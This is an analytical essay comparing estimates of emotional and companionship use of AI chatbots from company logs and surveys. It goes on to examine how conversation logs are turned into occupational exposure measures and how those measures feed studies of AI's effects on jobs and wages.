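Rawlings argues that reviews are more candid than Reddit posts because people write them for the developer rather than an audience. That is plausible, but reviewers are still a selected group. People are more likely to write a review when they love or hate an app, or when it prompts them for a rating. Someone who uses Claude on an office computer has no reason to visit an app store, so reviews probably make work use look rarer than it is.

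A review can also describe what a user couldn't do. When ChatGPT's pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli became popular in 2025, people left bad reviews for Grok and Gemini because those apps couldn't make them. Such reviews show unmet demand, which counts of visits or hours miss, but they are poor evidence of use.

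## Why estimates of emotional and companionship use differ so widely

Estimates of how much people use AI for emotional support or company range from less than 1% to 72%. Researchers call such use affective, and usually include personal advice in it. The low figures mostly come from company logs and the high ones from surveys of young people. Most of the gap comes from differences in what each source counts, but some remains after adjusting for that.

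### The estimates

In OpenAI's 2025 paper, 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games or role-play. Both categories fall under self-expression, which Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* puts at 5%. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the messages were sent by adults with personal accounts between May 2024 and July 2025.

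Self-expression may have grown since then. The shares Rijo and Southern give for the other named topics in September 2026 add up to about 83%, leaving about 17% for self-expression and "other/unknown" combined. That remainder was about 11% in the 2025 paper's latest figures. Self-expression could account for all of the increase or none of it. OpenAI's newer sampling method also gives long conversations more weight, so the two remainders aren't strictly comparable.

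Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations were affective, and that less than 0.5% were companionship or role-play. A March 2025 study by OpenAI and MIT searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of affective use, such as looking for comfort or expressing affection, and found none in the vast majority. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports OpenAI's later estimate that 0.15% of users send messages in a given week that suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

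Surveys give much higher figures. Pew found that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Its *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 12% do. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that a third of 2,028 people surveyed had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction in the past year. In a survey published in JAMA Network Open, 34% of 1,500 people aged 18 to 24 had used chatbots for mental health support. The highest figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises parents on technology, which found that 72% of teenagers had used an "AI companion" at least once.

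| Source | Population | What counts | Unit | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 paper | Adults with personal ChatGPT accounts | Relationships and personal reflection | Messages | May 2024 to July 2025 | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's 2025 paper | The same | Games and role-play | Messages | The same | 0.4% |
| Campaign Asia, on the same paper | The same | All self-expression, including small talk | Messages | Mid-2025 | 5% |
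| Signals, from Rijo and Southern | The same | All self-expression | Messages | September 2026 | At most about 17% |
| Anthropic | Adults on Claude's Free and Pro plans | Personal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, role-play | Conversations | April 2025 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI and MIT | ChatGPT users | Signs of affective use | Conversations | Published March 2025 | Absent from the vast majority |
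| OpenAI, in Axios | ChatGPT users | Possible heightened attachment | Users | One week in 2025 | 0.15% |
| Pew | US adults | Emotional support or advice | People | "Ever use", February 2026 | 10% |
| Pew | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Emotional support or advice | People | Autumn 2025 | 12% |
| UK AI Security Institute | People in the UK | Emotional support, companionship, social interaction | People | Past year, 2025 | 33% |
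| JAMA Network Open | People aged 18 to 24 | Mental health support | People | Ever | 34% |
| JAMA Network Open | The same | The same | People | Past month | 27% |
| Common Sense Media | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Using an "AI companion" | People | At least once, by spring 2025 | 72% |

### From messages to people

Most of the low figures are shares of messages or conversations, and all the high ones are shares of people. In 2025, ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users sent about 17.5 billion messages a week, or 22 each. Of those messages, 1.9%, or about 330 million, were about relationships and personal reflection. The share of users who sent them depends on how many each person sent.

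| Such messages per person in a week | People | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 million | 42% |
| 5 | 67 million | 8% |
| 20 | 17 million | 2% |

We can check this against the British survey, in which 8% of people used AI for emotional purposes weekly. General assistants such as ChatGPT accounted for nearly six in ten of the uses, followed by voice assistants such as Alexa. If the same split holds for weekly users, about 5% of people used a general assistant this way each week. If half the population uses a general assistant in a given week, those people make up about 10% of its users. They would need to send only about four messages each that week to produce ChatGPT's 1.9%.

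Four messages a week seems low for someone who regularly talks to ChatGPT about their troubles, perhaps because the 2025 paper gave long and short conversations equal weight. If conversations about relationships and feelings were three times as long as others, they would make up about 5.5% of all messages, and each person would send about 12 of them a week. With that correction, a message share of 1.9% and a weekly user share of 10% are compatible.

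### Ever, last month and last week

Surveys find more use when they ask about a longer period, but the size of the increase varies widely. In Britain, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, so about three-quarters of those who had done it did it less than once a week. In the JAMA Network Open survey, 34% had ever used chatbots for mental health support and 27% had done so in the past month, or about four in five of those who had ever tried it.

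The British survey compares use over a year with weekly use, while the other compares lifetime use with use over a month, so some of this difference is to be expected. The young people may also have started using chatbots recently, in which case "ever" covers little more than the past few months. OpenAI found that people try more kinds of task the longer they use ChatGPT, so as chatbots get older, the share who have *ever* asked for emotional support will rise even if the share who do so each week stays the same.

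The time periods covered by the questions can't explain the gap between the JAMA Network Open survey and Pew's survey of adults. The JAMA Network Open survey's figure for the past month alone, 27%, is almost three times Pew's 10%, even though Pew's question had no time limit.

### Young people and all adults

In Pew's survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 49% of all adults. The 20% of users who ask for emotional support amount to about 10% of all adults. If young users were just as likely to ask for it, their higher adoption alone would raise the figure to 13% of adults under 30.

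Young users are probably also more likely than older ones to ask chatbots for mental health support. If they were twice as likely as the average user, the figure would be about 26%, still well below 34%. For the figure to reach 34%, just over half of young chatbot users would need to have used one for this purpose.

Pew's survey of teenagers makes the 34% harder to explain, because only 12% of them had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Since 64% used chatbots at all, that is 19% of teenage users, almost the same as the 20% of adult users. For both surveys to be right, use would have to nearly triple between the ages of 13 to 17 and 18 to 24. Leaving home and starting work or university might increase it, but probably not that much.

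Question wording doesn't help explain the gap, because "mental health support" sounds narrower than "emotional support or advice" and should produce a lower figure. Chance can't explain it either, since a random sample of 1,500 has a margin of error of about 2.4 points on a figure of 34%. How the pollsters found respondents and how comfortable respondents felt may matter more. Pew reaches teenagers through their parents, and a 15-year-old may hesitate to report something private on a survey that a parent agreed to. Adults may hesitate too. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support.

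### What the teenagers were asked

Common Sense Media's 72% figure is the most likely to mislead. NORC carried out the survey with 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025. The survey described AI companions as digital friends or characters that someone can text or talk to at any time. It contrasted them with assistants that mainly answer questions or carry out tasks, and excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that only answer questions. But its examples of companion use included chatting about your day and talking through feelings.

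People do both of those things with ChatGPT. The definition excludes using ChatGPT for help with an essay, but a teenager who had once told it about an argument with a friend, or had spent ten minutes getting an AI pirate character to say silly things, could reasonably answer yes.

A Pew figure from later that year suggests that many teenagers understood the definition broadly. Pew found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots of any kind, which is lower than the 72% who said they had used a companion, even though companions should be only one kind of chatbot. Some teenagers had probably tried a companion once and wouldn't say that they "use" chatbots. Others may have counted characters in games or social media apps, which they don't think of as chatbots.

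Pew also found that 9% of teenagers used Character.ai. Even if four other companion apps were each as popular and no teenager used more than one, the five together would reach only 45% of teenagers. Much of the 72% must therefore be teenagers who used general assistants or AI characters inside other products, or who tried a companion app and stopped.

Common Sense Media's more detailed results are more useful. It found that 52% of teenagers used companions at least a few times a month, and 33% had used them for social interaction or relationships, which included practising conversation, emotional support, role-play, friendship and romance. In Pew's survey, 16% of teenagers used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Since the same person could say yes to both, between 16% and 28% did at least one. That range is reasonably close to 33%, given that Pew's two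 items leave out role-play and practising conversation.

The two surveys therefore roughly agree that between a sixth and a third of American teenagers have used AI for something social or emotional. The 72% figure includes any teenager who has had at least one playful or personal exchange with an AI character or assistant. A parent would probably take "uses an AI companion" to mean having an AI friend, but the figure doesn't show that most teenagers have one.

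### Companion apps and general assistants

The logs of ChatGPT and Claude leave out companion apps, which could greatly change the total. By the rough estimates given earlier, Americans spent about 705 million hours on companion apps in the first quarter of 2026, and might have spent 1.5 billion hours on general assistants on their phones. Companion apps would then make up about 32% of the combined time. Only a third of young companion-app users told Sensor Tower they wanted genuine companionship. If they also account for a third of the hours, companionship on these apps alone would make up about 11% of the combined time.

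This calculation leaves out desktop computers, where people do much of their work with AI, so 11% is probably too high as a share of all time spent with AI. But it shows that estimates of a 2% share on ChatGPT and a much larger share of all AI use can both be right.

The type of app is an unreliable guide to what people use it for. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of the companion app Replika, and interviewed 30 people. Some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, and others used Replika as a writing assistant. The paper cites earlier studies in which about a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion, and another in which about 10% of Replika users used it for practical purposes. Its own participants all spent more than three hours a week with one of the two products, and many came from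 social media groups devoted to them. The study therefore shows that these uses overlap, but not how often.

"Companion" also means different things in different surveys. Pew found that 20% of chatbot users say they use one for emotional support or advice, which is close to the earlier studies' figure of a fifth. Only 8% of users, or about 4% of all adults, say they use one for companionship, so many people who use a chatbot for emotional support or advice evidently don't think of that as companionship.

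### Narrow and broad definitions

Estimates from OpenAI's own data can be 0.4%, 1.9%, 5% or 13%, depending on the definition. The 13% is the share of messages OpenAI classes as "expressing", because they neither ask for information nor request a task. "I had an awesome day" counts, but "My wife is mad at me, what should I do?" probably counts as asking. The 13% therefore includes small talk and leaves out much of what most people would call emotional support.

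For some purposes, the 1.9% figure also leaves out too much, because OpenAI's classifier assigns each message only one topic and puts some emotional messages under health or writing.

Anthropic can assign a conversation to more than one affective category. Its *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) defines counselling as help with personal problems and distress, and coaching as help with personal growth, excluding sports and business. A conversation counts as companionship if the user wants friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or a mutual emotional connection. Most conversations in every category except sexual role-play also counted as interpersonal advice, so people who came for company often wanted advice too.

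Before looking for affective use, Anthropic removed conversations that were mainly about producing content, such as adverts for a coaching business or stories written without back-and-forth. It also removed role-play with fewer than four messages from the user. In the appendix, Anthropic tested whether the remaining categories missed much by having Claude judge separately whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant to the user. Of the conversations Claude judged significant, 86% also fell into an affective category. Where the two judgements disagreed most, the conversations often involved medical information, dream interpretation or poetry.

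That limits how much the narrow categories can matter. If every affective conversation were emotionally significant, the 2.9% would be 86% of the total, which would be about 3.4%. If some weren't, the total would be lower. So by Claude's own judgement, the categories missed at most about half a percentage point. The larger omissions would be among the conversations that Anthropic had already removed as content creation, such as one in which someone works through their grief by writing a short story.

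Classifier errors could shift the figure more than that. Three human raters labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, and Claude's labels for conversation type matched theirs 84.3% of the time. We can't work out from this how often Claude wrongly flags conversations in ordinary traffic. If it identified 90% of affective conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the true share of affective conversations would be about 2.1%. Anthropic acknowledges that two of its groups, one labelled romantic role-play and the other companionship, may have been ordinary relationship advice.

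Asking a broader question about the same product doubles the result. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* describes a later analysis in which people asked for personal advice, such as whether to take a job or leave a relationship, in about 6% of one million Claude conversations. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Relationship advice was therefore about 0.7% of all conversations. The 6% is about 60,000 conversations. The university describes it as tens of thousands of people, but some people may have had several of these conversations.

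Donated conversations also give higher shares than OpenAI's 1.9%. Mental health was the topic of 5.7% of conversations in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, and 4.4% of conversations in the Rutgers University panel involved emotional support. Both studies used broader categories than OpenAI, and the people who donated may differ from other users. Still, emotional support accounts for at most about a tenth of messages or conversations on a general assistant under any definition in these studies. The broad "companion" label in *Bowling with ChatGPT* covers 14.2% of all turns, but much of that is role-play.

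### How much comes from a few heavy users

The study by OpenAI and MIT found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. These people were unusual even among heavy users, and they were more likely to agree, for example, that they considered ChatGPT a friend.

Anthropic's appendix seems to contradict this. It concludes that a few heavy users aren't driving the results, because no affective category had more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample. But if a random sample contains only a small fraction of all conversations, even heavy users will usually appear in it only once. Suppose everyone with affective conversations had 20 of them during the study's 13 days, and Anthropic sampled one conversation in 100. About 82% of these people wouldn't appear in the sample, and the rest would appear 1.1 times on average. So the average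 could be 1.15 even if nearly everyone in the sample were a heavy user.

Anthropic partly acknowledges this, noting that its result doesn't mean such users don't exist. In its main article, it adds that it didn't analyze individual users, so it can't easily study emotional dependency. To measure concentration, it would need to randomly sample people and count all their conversations.

Counting conversations also gives a very long conversation the same weight as a short one. Anthropic found people working through trauma and workplace conflicts in conversations with more than 50 messages from the user, and found that some conversations that began as coaching turned into companionship. If affective conversations were four times as long as others, a 2.9% share of conversations would be about an 11% share of messages. Anthropic doesn't report how long affective conversations are, but counting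 messages instead of conversations could by itself make affective use look several times larger.

The second half of the OpenAI and MIT study examined whether heavy use does harm. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Because the researchers chose what many participants talked about, the trial can't show how common emotional use is.

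People who used ChatGPT most during the trial reported more loneliness and emotional dependence and less contact with other people. But the researchers hadn't assigned how much anyone used it, so lonely people may have used it more. The researchers did assign voice or text and the type of conversation, with mixed effects. Voice seemed to help at first compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

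The result from Anthropic's logs is more encouraging but weaker. People's language usually became slightly more positive by the end of an affective conversation, but as Anthropic points out, people tend to describe a problem at the start and discuss it more neutrally later, which would produce the same pattern even if they felt no better. Neither result shows whether the assistant makes a few heavy users worse off.

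### Marginal or widespread

People have used the same figure to support opposite conclusions. Anthropic presented its 2.9% figure as a sign that affective use is relatively rare. Axios covered the report under the headline *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), which suggested that emotional support had become one of Claude's main roles.

People send assistants far more messages about writing, practical questions and facts than about their feelings, so it is fair to call affective use marginal as a share of overall use. Companionship in the strict sense also appears rare on general assistants. Romantic and sexual role-play made up less than 0.1% of Claude's conversations, but Claude's training discourages it, so the figure is weak evidence of how common it is on products that allow or encourage it.

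Emotional and companionship use can be a tiny share of traffic and still involve more people than most health services ever see. Pew's figure of 10% of American adults, the lowest of the adult surveys, is more than 25 million people. OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, applied to 800 million weekly users, is 1.2 million people a week whose messages suggest heightened attachment, and OpenAI now puts its users at more than 1 billion.

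People who call emotional use of AI widespread are right that asking an AI for emotional help has become ordinary, especially among the young. But they are wrong when they treat everyone who has ever done so as dependent on it, or every user of an "AI companion" as lonely. Most people in the British survey who had used AI for emotional purposes did so less than once a week, which looks more like occasionally confiding in an acquaintance than having a therapist.

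Differences in unit, period and definition can explain why the company logs differ from Pew's and the British figures, but the JAMA Network Open result is still too high to be consistent with Pew's. OpenAI already counts the users who show signs of attachment each week. It could narrow the range of estimates by publishing the same kind of count for ordinary emotional support, by age group, over a week and over a year.

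## How usage figures become claims about jobs

Conversation logs record what people ask an assistant to do, but not whether anyone gains or loses a job. To study employment with these logs, researchers match conversations to tasks and tasks to occupations. They then check whether jobs or wages have fallen in the occupations where AI use looks highest.

### From a conversation to an occupation

Suppose a furniture shop's marketing manager asks Claude why the "buy" button on the shop's website has stopped working, and Claude corrects a few lines of code. A classifier labels the conversation as work and matches it to the closest task in O*NET, modifying software to correct errors. Anthropic found that this was the most common task on Claude.ai in November 2025, at 6% of conversations. O*NET lists that task under programming jobs, so the conversation counts as evidence that AI does part of a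 programmer's work.

| Step | Assumption | How it could fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Label the conversation as work | The text reveals its purpose | Someone with a hobby website could ask the same question |
| Pick a task | The label captures what Claude did | A two-minute repair and the overhaul of a large program can get the same label |
| Assign the task to an occupation | The person typing does that job | The manager isn't a programmer |
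| Count the task as one AI does | Claude's users show what happens across the occupation | Most programmers might still fix errors themselves |
| Average an occupation's tasks | Everyone in it divides their time in the same way | Some programmers rarely fix errors |
| Treat the result as a risk to jobs | Employers need fewer people when AI does part of the work | Cheaper repairs could lead shops to order more software |

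The weakest assumption is that the person typing holds the job the task belongs to. Chin and Richmond (2026) tested it for OpenAI in *Work at the Frontier*. They classified more than 800,000 work messages sent from individual ChatGPT accounts by Americans in eight occupation groups, who had stated their role when they signed up for a company account. Generic work that many occupations share, such as writing emails, made up 61.5% of the messages. Another 21.8% matched the sender's own occupation and 16.8% matched a different one. Of the messages that weren't generic, 43.5% were about another occupation's tasks. That share was 75% for designers and 77% for people in customer experience.

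The true figure could be higher or lower than 43.5%. People with a company account may do their main work there and use their individual account for odd jobs, which would make the figure too high. Classifier mistakes would probably raise it too, since a wrong label is more likely to be one of the seven other groups than the sender's own. But Chin and Richmond excluded specialised messages that fit none of the eight groups, such as those about healthcare, which lowers the figure.

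Even a modest amount of such use can account for most of the evidence about an occupation. Engineering tasks made up an average of 7.4% of messages from people in the other seven groups. At that rate, if one worker in ten were an engineer, everyone sent the same number of messages, and 30% of engineers' messages were about engineering, people who aren't engineers would send more than two-thirds of the engineering messages.

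Those messages could still matter to engineers. A programmer has lost work if the marketing manager used to pay a freelancer to repair the website, but not if the button would otherwise have stayed broken, and the logs look the same in both cases. The manager's own job may also change, since OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) reports that tasks from other occupations can become a regular part of how someone uses AI.

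### Theoretical and observed exposure

Theoretical exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up, whether or not anyone uses a model for those tasks. The usual scores come from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 scored a task as 1 if a model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

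In early 2026 Anthropic introduced observed exposure, which it describes as a measure of displacement risk. A task counts only if it is theoretically possible for a model and appears often enough in work-related Claude traffic. It gets full weight if people hand it over entirely and half weight if they work on it with Claude. Anthropic then averages the tasks by how much working time each takes up. For an invented programming job, the calculation might look like this:

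| Task | Share of time | Theoretical score | Use on Claude | Adds to theoretical exposure | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix errors | 40% | 1 | Handed over | 40% | 40% |
| Write new programs | 30% | 1 | Done together | 30% | 15% |
| Train colleagues | 10% | 0.5 | Too rare to count | 5% | 0% |
| Visit clients | 20% | 0 | None | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 75% | 55% |

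If most conversations about fixing errors came from people like the marketing manager, and the task would fall below the minimum without them, observed exposure based on programmers alone would be 15%.

Computer programmers rank highest, with an observed exposure of 75%. A task counts as covered once it passes the minimum, even if most programmers still do it by hand, so this figure doesn't mean that Claude does three-quarters of their work. Similarly, according to Anthropic's March report, about 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks performed using Claude. Anthropic adds up tasks seen in several samples, and a job's tasks can count even if nobody in that job has used Claude for them. The 49% figure therefore doesn't show that AI does a quarter of the work in half of all jobs.

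For computer and mathematical occupations as a group, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Anthropic gives the example of authorising prescription refills, a task that a model could speed up but that Anthropic hasn't seen Claude do. Legal limits, missing software or the need for a human check could explain such gaps. So could pharmacies using another company's AI, which wouldn't appear in Claude's logs.

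The choice of measure affects which workers look vulnerable. Office and administrative jobs have a theoretical exposure of 90%, nearly as high as computing jobs, so a government that relied on this measure might offer retraining to almost every clerk. If it used observed exposure instead, more of the help would go to programmers, customer service representatives and data entry workers. Neither measure shows hardship. Workers in the top quarter for observed exposure earned 47% more on average than those with none, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of those with none.

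### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic gives automated tasks more weight because it expects that handing a whole task to an AI will affect jobs more than getting help with one. It sorts conversations into five kinds, two of which count as automation and three as augmentation.

| Kind | Group | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user gives Claude a task, such as translating a document, with little further input |
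| Feedback loop | Automation | Claude does the task and the user sends corrections, such as "make it more casual" |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user and Claude develop the work together |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user asks for information or an explanation |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user asks for feedback on their own work |

A feedback loop is hard to distinguish from task iteration. Someone who asks for a draft and then requests five changes could be correcting Claude or collaborating with it, and the classifier's choice determines which side of the split the conversation counts toward.

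| Claude.ai data from | Automation | Augmentation | Directive conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

In August, automation overtook augmentation for the first time, which Anthropic thought might reflect better models and more trust in them. Three months later augmentation was ahead again, and it rose slightly again in February 2026.

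Anthropic suggests that new features, including file creation and a memory of past conversations, encouraged collaboration in the autumn. That's possible, but file creation could just as easily encourage people to hand over the whole job. Between August and November, Anthropic also changed the model that classified the conversations. It says such changes tend to have modest effects, but a modest effect could account for much of a four-point fall. Running the new classifier on the August conversations would show how much of the fall came from the change of model.

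A change in the mix of users doesn't explain the February result. Contrary to its own hypothesis, Anthropic found that people who had joined at least six months earlier collaborated with Claude more and gave it fewer directive tasks than newer users did. New sign-ups should therefore have pushed the split towards automation, but augmentation rose while sign-ups were increasing.

The automated share of chat conversations could fall without anyone changing how they work, if people move automated tasks to other products. If 49 of 100 conversations are automated and 10 of those 49 move to Claude Code, 39 of the remaining 90 are automated, or 43%. Programmers did move some work out of chat, but Anthropic found that the November shift towards augmentation was broad-based across occupation groups, so coding alone can't explain it.

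In November about three-quarters of API traffic was automated, compared with 45% in chat. Businesses do use the API to run tasks without a person present, but Anthropic's sampling exaggerates the contrast. Each API record contains a single request and reply, even when it comes from the middle of a longer exchange. An hour-long session in which a programmer refines code with Claude could therefore appear as a series of separate instructions. In February automation fell sharply in the API data, even though coding's share had grown.

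It doesn't follow from November's chat figures that AI mostly assists workers, or from the API figures that it mostly replaces them. Even on their own, the chat figures don't show a steady trend in either direction.

In its June report, Anthropic also rated how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 to 5. This differs from automation, because people can hand over a task completely, such as translating a paragraph, and still leave Claude few decisions. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kind of task, and the rest from the kinds of output they wanted. If delegation is growing mainly in agents, the automation split in chat will not show it.

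### Asking and doing on ChatGPT

OpenAI sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing. It counts a message as doing if it requests output that the model mainly creates, even if the user hasn't handed over a whole task. If someone writes a report with ChatGPT over ten messages, each requesting a new paragraph or a revision, OpenAI may count ten doing messages where Anthropic would count one conversation of task iteration, which it classes as augmentation. OpenAI counts 56% of work messages as doing, but that can't show that people automate 56% of the work they bring to ChatGPT.

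The share of American work requests that seek advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, Rijo reports. This rise does not show that AI is helping people instead of replacing them, because people also pay for advice. If a shop owner asks ChatGPT about a lease instead of asking a lawyer, the lawyer loses a client, but OpenAI would class the conversation as "asking" and Anthropic would class it as "learning". Among respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users, 27% said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. Neither company's categories show whether a conversation replaced paid work.

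### The Economic Index Survey

Anthropic launched that survey, the Economic Index Survey, in April 2026 to learn what the logs can't show. It invited a random sample of Claude users and linked each of about 9,700 respondents to up to 20 of their sessions, chosen at random from mid-May to early June. It left out people with fewer than five sessions.

The survey gives further evidence that tasks are a poor guide to people's jobs. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. If managers use Claude as often as everyone else, at most about a sixth of their sessions concern management. Anthropic thinks managers use Claude for other things, which is plausible since many respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks. But some of the gap may come from how sessions are labeled. A classifier may label a manager's email about a late delivery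 as office work, even if handling the delay is part of managing.

The survey also asked people what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, which Anthropic calls reported exposure, and what share it could do in 12 months. They chose from five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all". Close to six in ten picked a higher band for next year, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. Reported exposure was higher in occupations with higher observed and theoretical exposure, but the expected increase was about the same across occupations.

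Reported exposure was systematically higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. Anthropic offers two explanations for the gap between reported and observed exposure: not everyone does every task in an occupation, and the survey reaches people who use AI more.

The first of these explanations can't produce the gap alone. Suppose half the people in an occupation only write reports, which AI can do, and the other half only visit clients, which it can't. The writers would report that AI can do 100% of their work and the visitors 0%, so the average would be 50%, the same as if everyone did both. The average would be higher only if more writers than visitors took the survey. If 80% of respondents were writers, for example, it would be 80%. The explanation therefore depends on who took part, which is a real problem in a survey of regular Claude users.

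But some gap would probably remain even with a perfect sample. Respondents said what AI could do, while observed exposure covers what people have done with Claude often enough to count, with half weight for shared tasks. People may also have had other companies' AI in mind. Converting each band to its midpoint widens the gap at the low end. If the five bands were equally wide, a cook who answered "almost none" would count as 10%, while cooks' observed exposure is zero. Anthropic concludes that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for", but the gap doesn't show that, because respondents were asked about AI's ability, not their use of it.

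The answers also depend on who gives them. People in high-income countries put the share of tasks AI can do about 10 points lower than people elsewhere, and people with at least 15 years' experience put it about 10 points lower than those in their first year. People who handed more tasks to Claude gave higher estimates, perhaps because they had seen what Claude could do or because they already believed in it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger difference between Anthropic's staff and US workers. More than half of the staff expected that by 2030 AI would be able to handle four-fifths or more of what they do now, but only 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs.

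Respondents worried more about other people's jobs than their own. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, which is slightly below the normal rate of job loss in the United States. When Anthropic asked these people why, 38% mentioned AI, so only about 4% of all respondents expected to lose their job and mentioned AI as a reason. But over a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job. A politician could cite either the 4% or the "over a third" figure as what Claude users expect AI to do to jobs.

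People who automated more were more optimistic about pay, job security and finding a new job, as well as about meaning, autonomy and human contact at work. This may be because enthusiasts automate more. Anthropic adjusted for how long people had used Claude, which hardly changed the result, but length of use is a rough measure of enthusiasm. Most respondents said AI made them faster (86%), widened the scope of their work (82%), improved its quality (69%), helped them learn more (68%) and made their skills more valuable (57%). People who delegated more were just as likely as others to say they learned more, but people can lose skills without noticing.

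Only 12% of respondents were women. Compared with men in similar occupations, women had a 7.3-point lower share of automated sessions and a 6.3-point lower share of sessions in Claude Code, and they spent more active time in chat. If half the respondents had been women and the difference in automation had held, the overall share of automated sessions would have been nearly 3 points lower.

Anthropic asked people what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half wanted to work with AI in jobs that still mattered, and just over half wanted it to take over the tedious parts. About a third hoped everyone would share the gains.

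### Studies of employment and wages

Economists have begun to compare occupations' exposure to AI with what happens to workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 6% to 16% in exposed occupations, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. It found the declines in occupations where Anthropic had classified Claude's use as mostly automation, but not where it was mostly augmentation. In 2025, Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab looked for changes in the mix of occupations across the economy and found nothing remarkable.

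Anthropic combined observed exposure with a US government household survey to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with those who had no exposure. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, uses Claude usage data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025.

| Study | Outcome | Result in exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
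| Brynjolfsson and co-authors | Employment at ages 22 to 25 | Down 6% to 16% |
| Anthropic | Unemployment | No clear change |
| Anthropic | Rate of starting new jobs at ages 22 to 25 | Down 14%, barely statistically significant |
| Edlich and Slok | Employment | No detectable effect |
| Edlich and Slok | Real wage growth | Down 6.7% |

These results are more compatible than they look. A graduate who can't find a first programming job may go back to school or take other work, which lowers hiring without raising unemployment among programmers. Anthropic's comparison could also detect only fairly large differences in unemployment, of about one percentage point or more, so it would show a recession among office workers but could miss its early stages.

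All these studies have trouble isolating AI's effect. Software companies faced higher interest rates after 2022, and any resulting fall in hiring would look like an effect of AI in a comparison between exposed and unexposed occupations. The decline among young workers is the most credible sign of an effect, because two data sources show it and Anthropic found no similar fall among workers over 25. But a general hiring slowdown that hit beginners hardest could also explain it.

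Results can change with the measure of exposure. Anthropic compared exposure with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure. At that rate, an occupation with 75% exposure would have projected growth 4.5 points lower over the decade than one with none. The relationship disappeared when Anthropic used theoretical exposure alone. Anthropic treats the link as some validation of its measure, but the link is with forecast growth, not actual growth. Anthropic also notes that past projections have added little beyond what extending existing trends would show.

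Another company's data could change the results too. Computer tasks made up only 6.7% of American work requests on ChatGPT, compared with about a third of Claude's conversations, so some of programmers' high exposure could reflect Claude's popularity with them. Observed exposure limits this problem by counting whether a task passes a minimum instead of how often it appears, but popularity still affects which tasks pass. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) matched 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot to O*NET activities and scored how far AI applies to each occupation. Repeating the employment studies with these scores would test whether the same occupations still fare worse.

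### Usage as an early indicator

The main argument for usage data is that it can show changes in work early. People can start using AI for a new task long before their employer rewrites a job description or a government revises its list of occupations. Economists can also use the data to decide where to look before large effects appear, which makes them less likely to choose whichever comparison happens to show an effect afterwards.

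Evidence from companies gives this some support. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical positions became a smaller share of the company's hiring as it used more agents. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Both accounts fit the fall in young people's hiring. But the 58 companies are all Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic is a fast-growing AI developer whose hiring may be a poor guide to hiring at a bank or a hospital.

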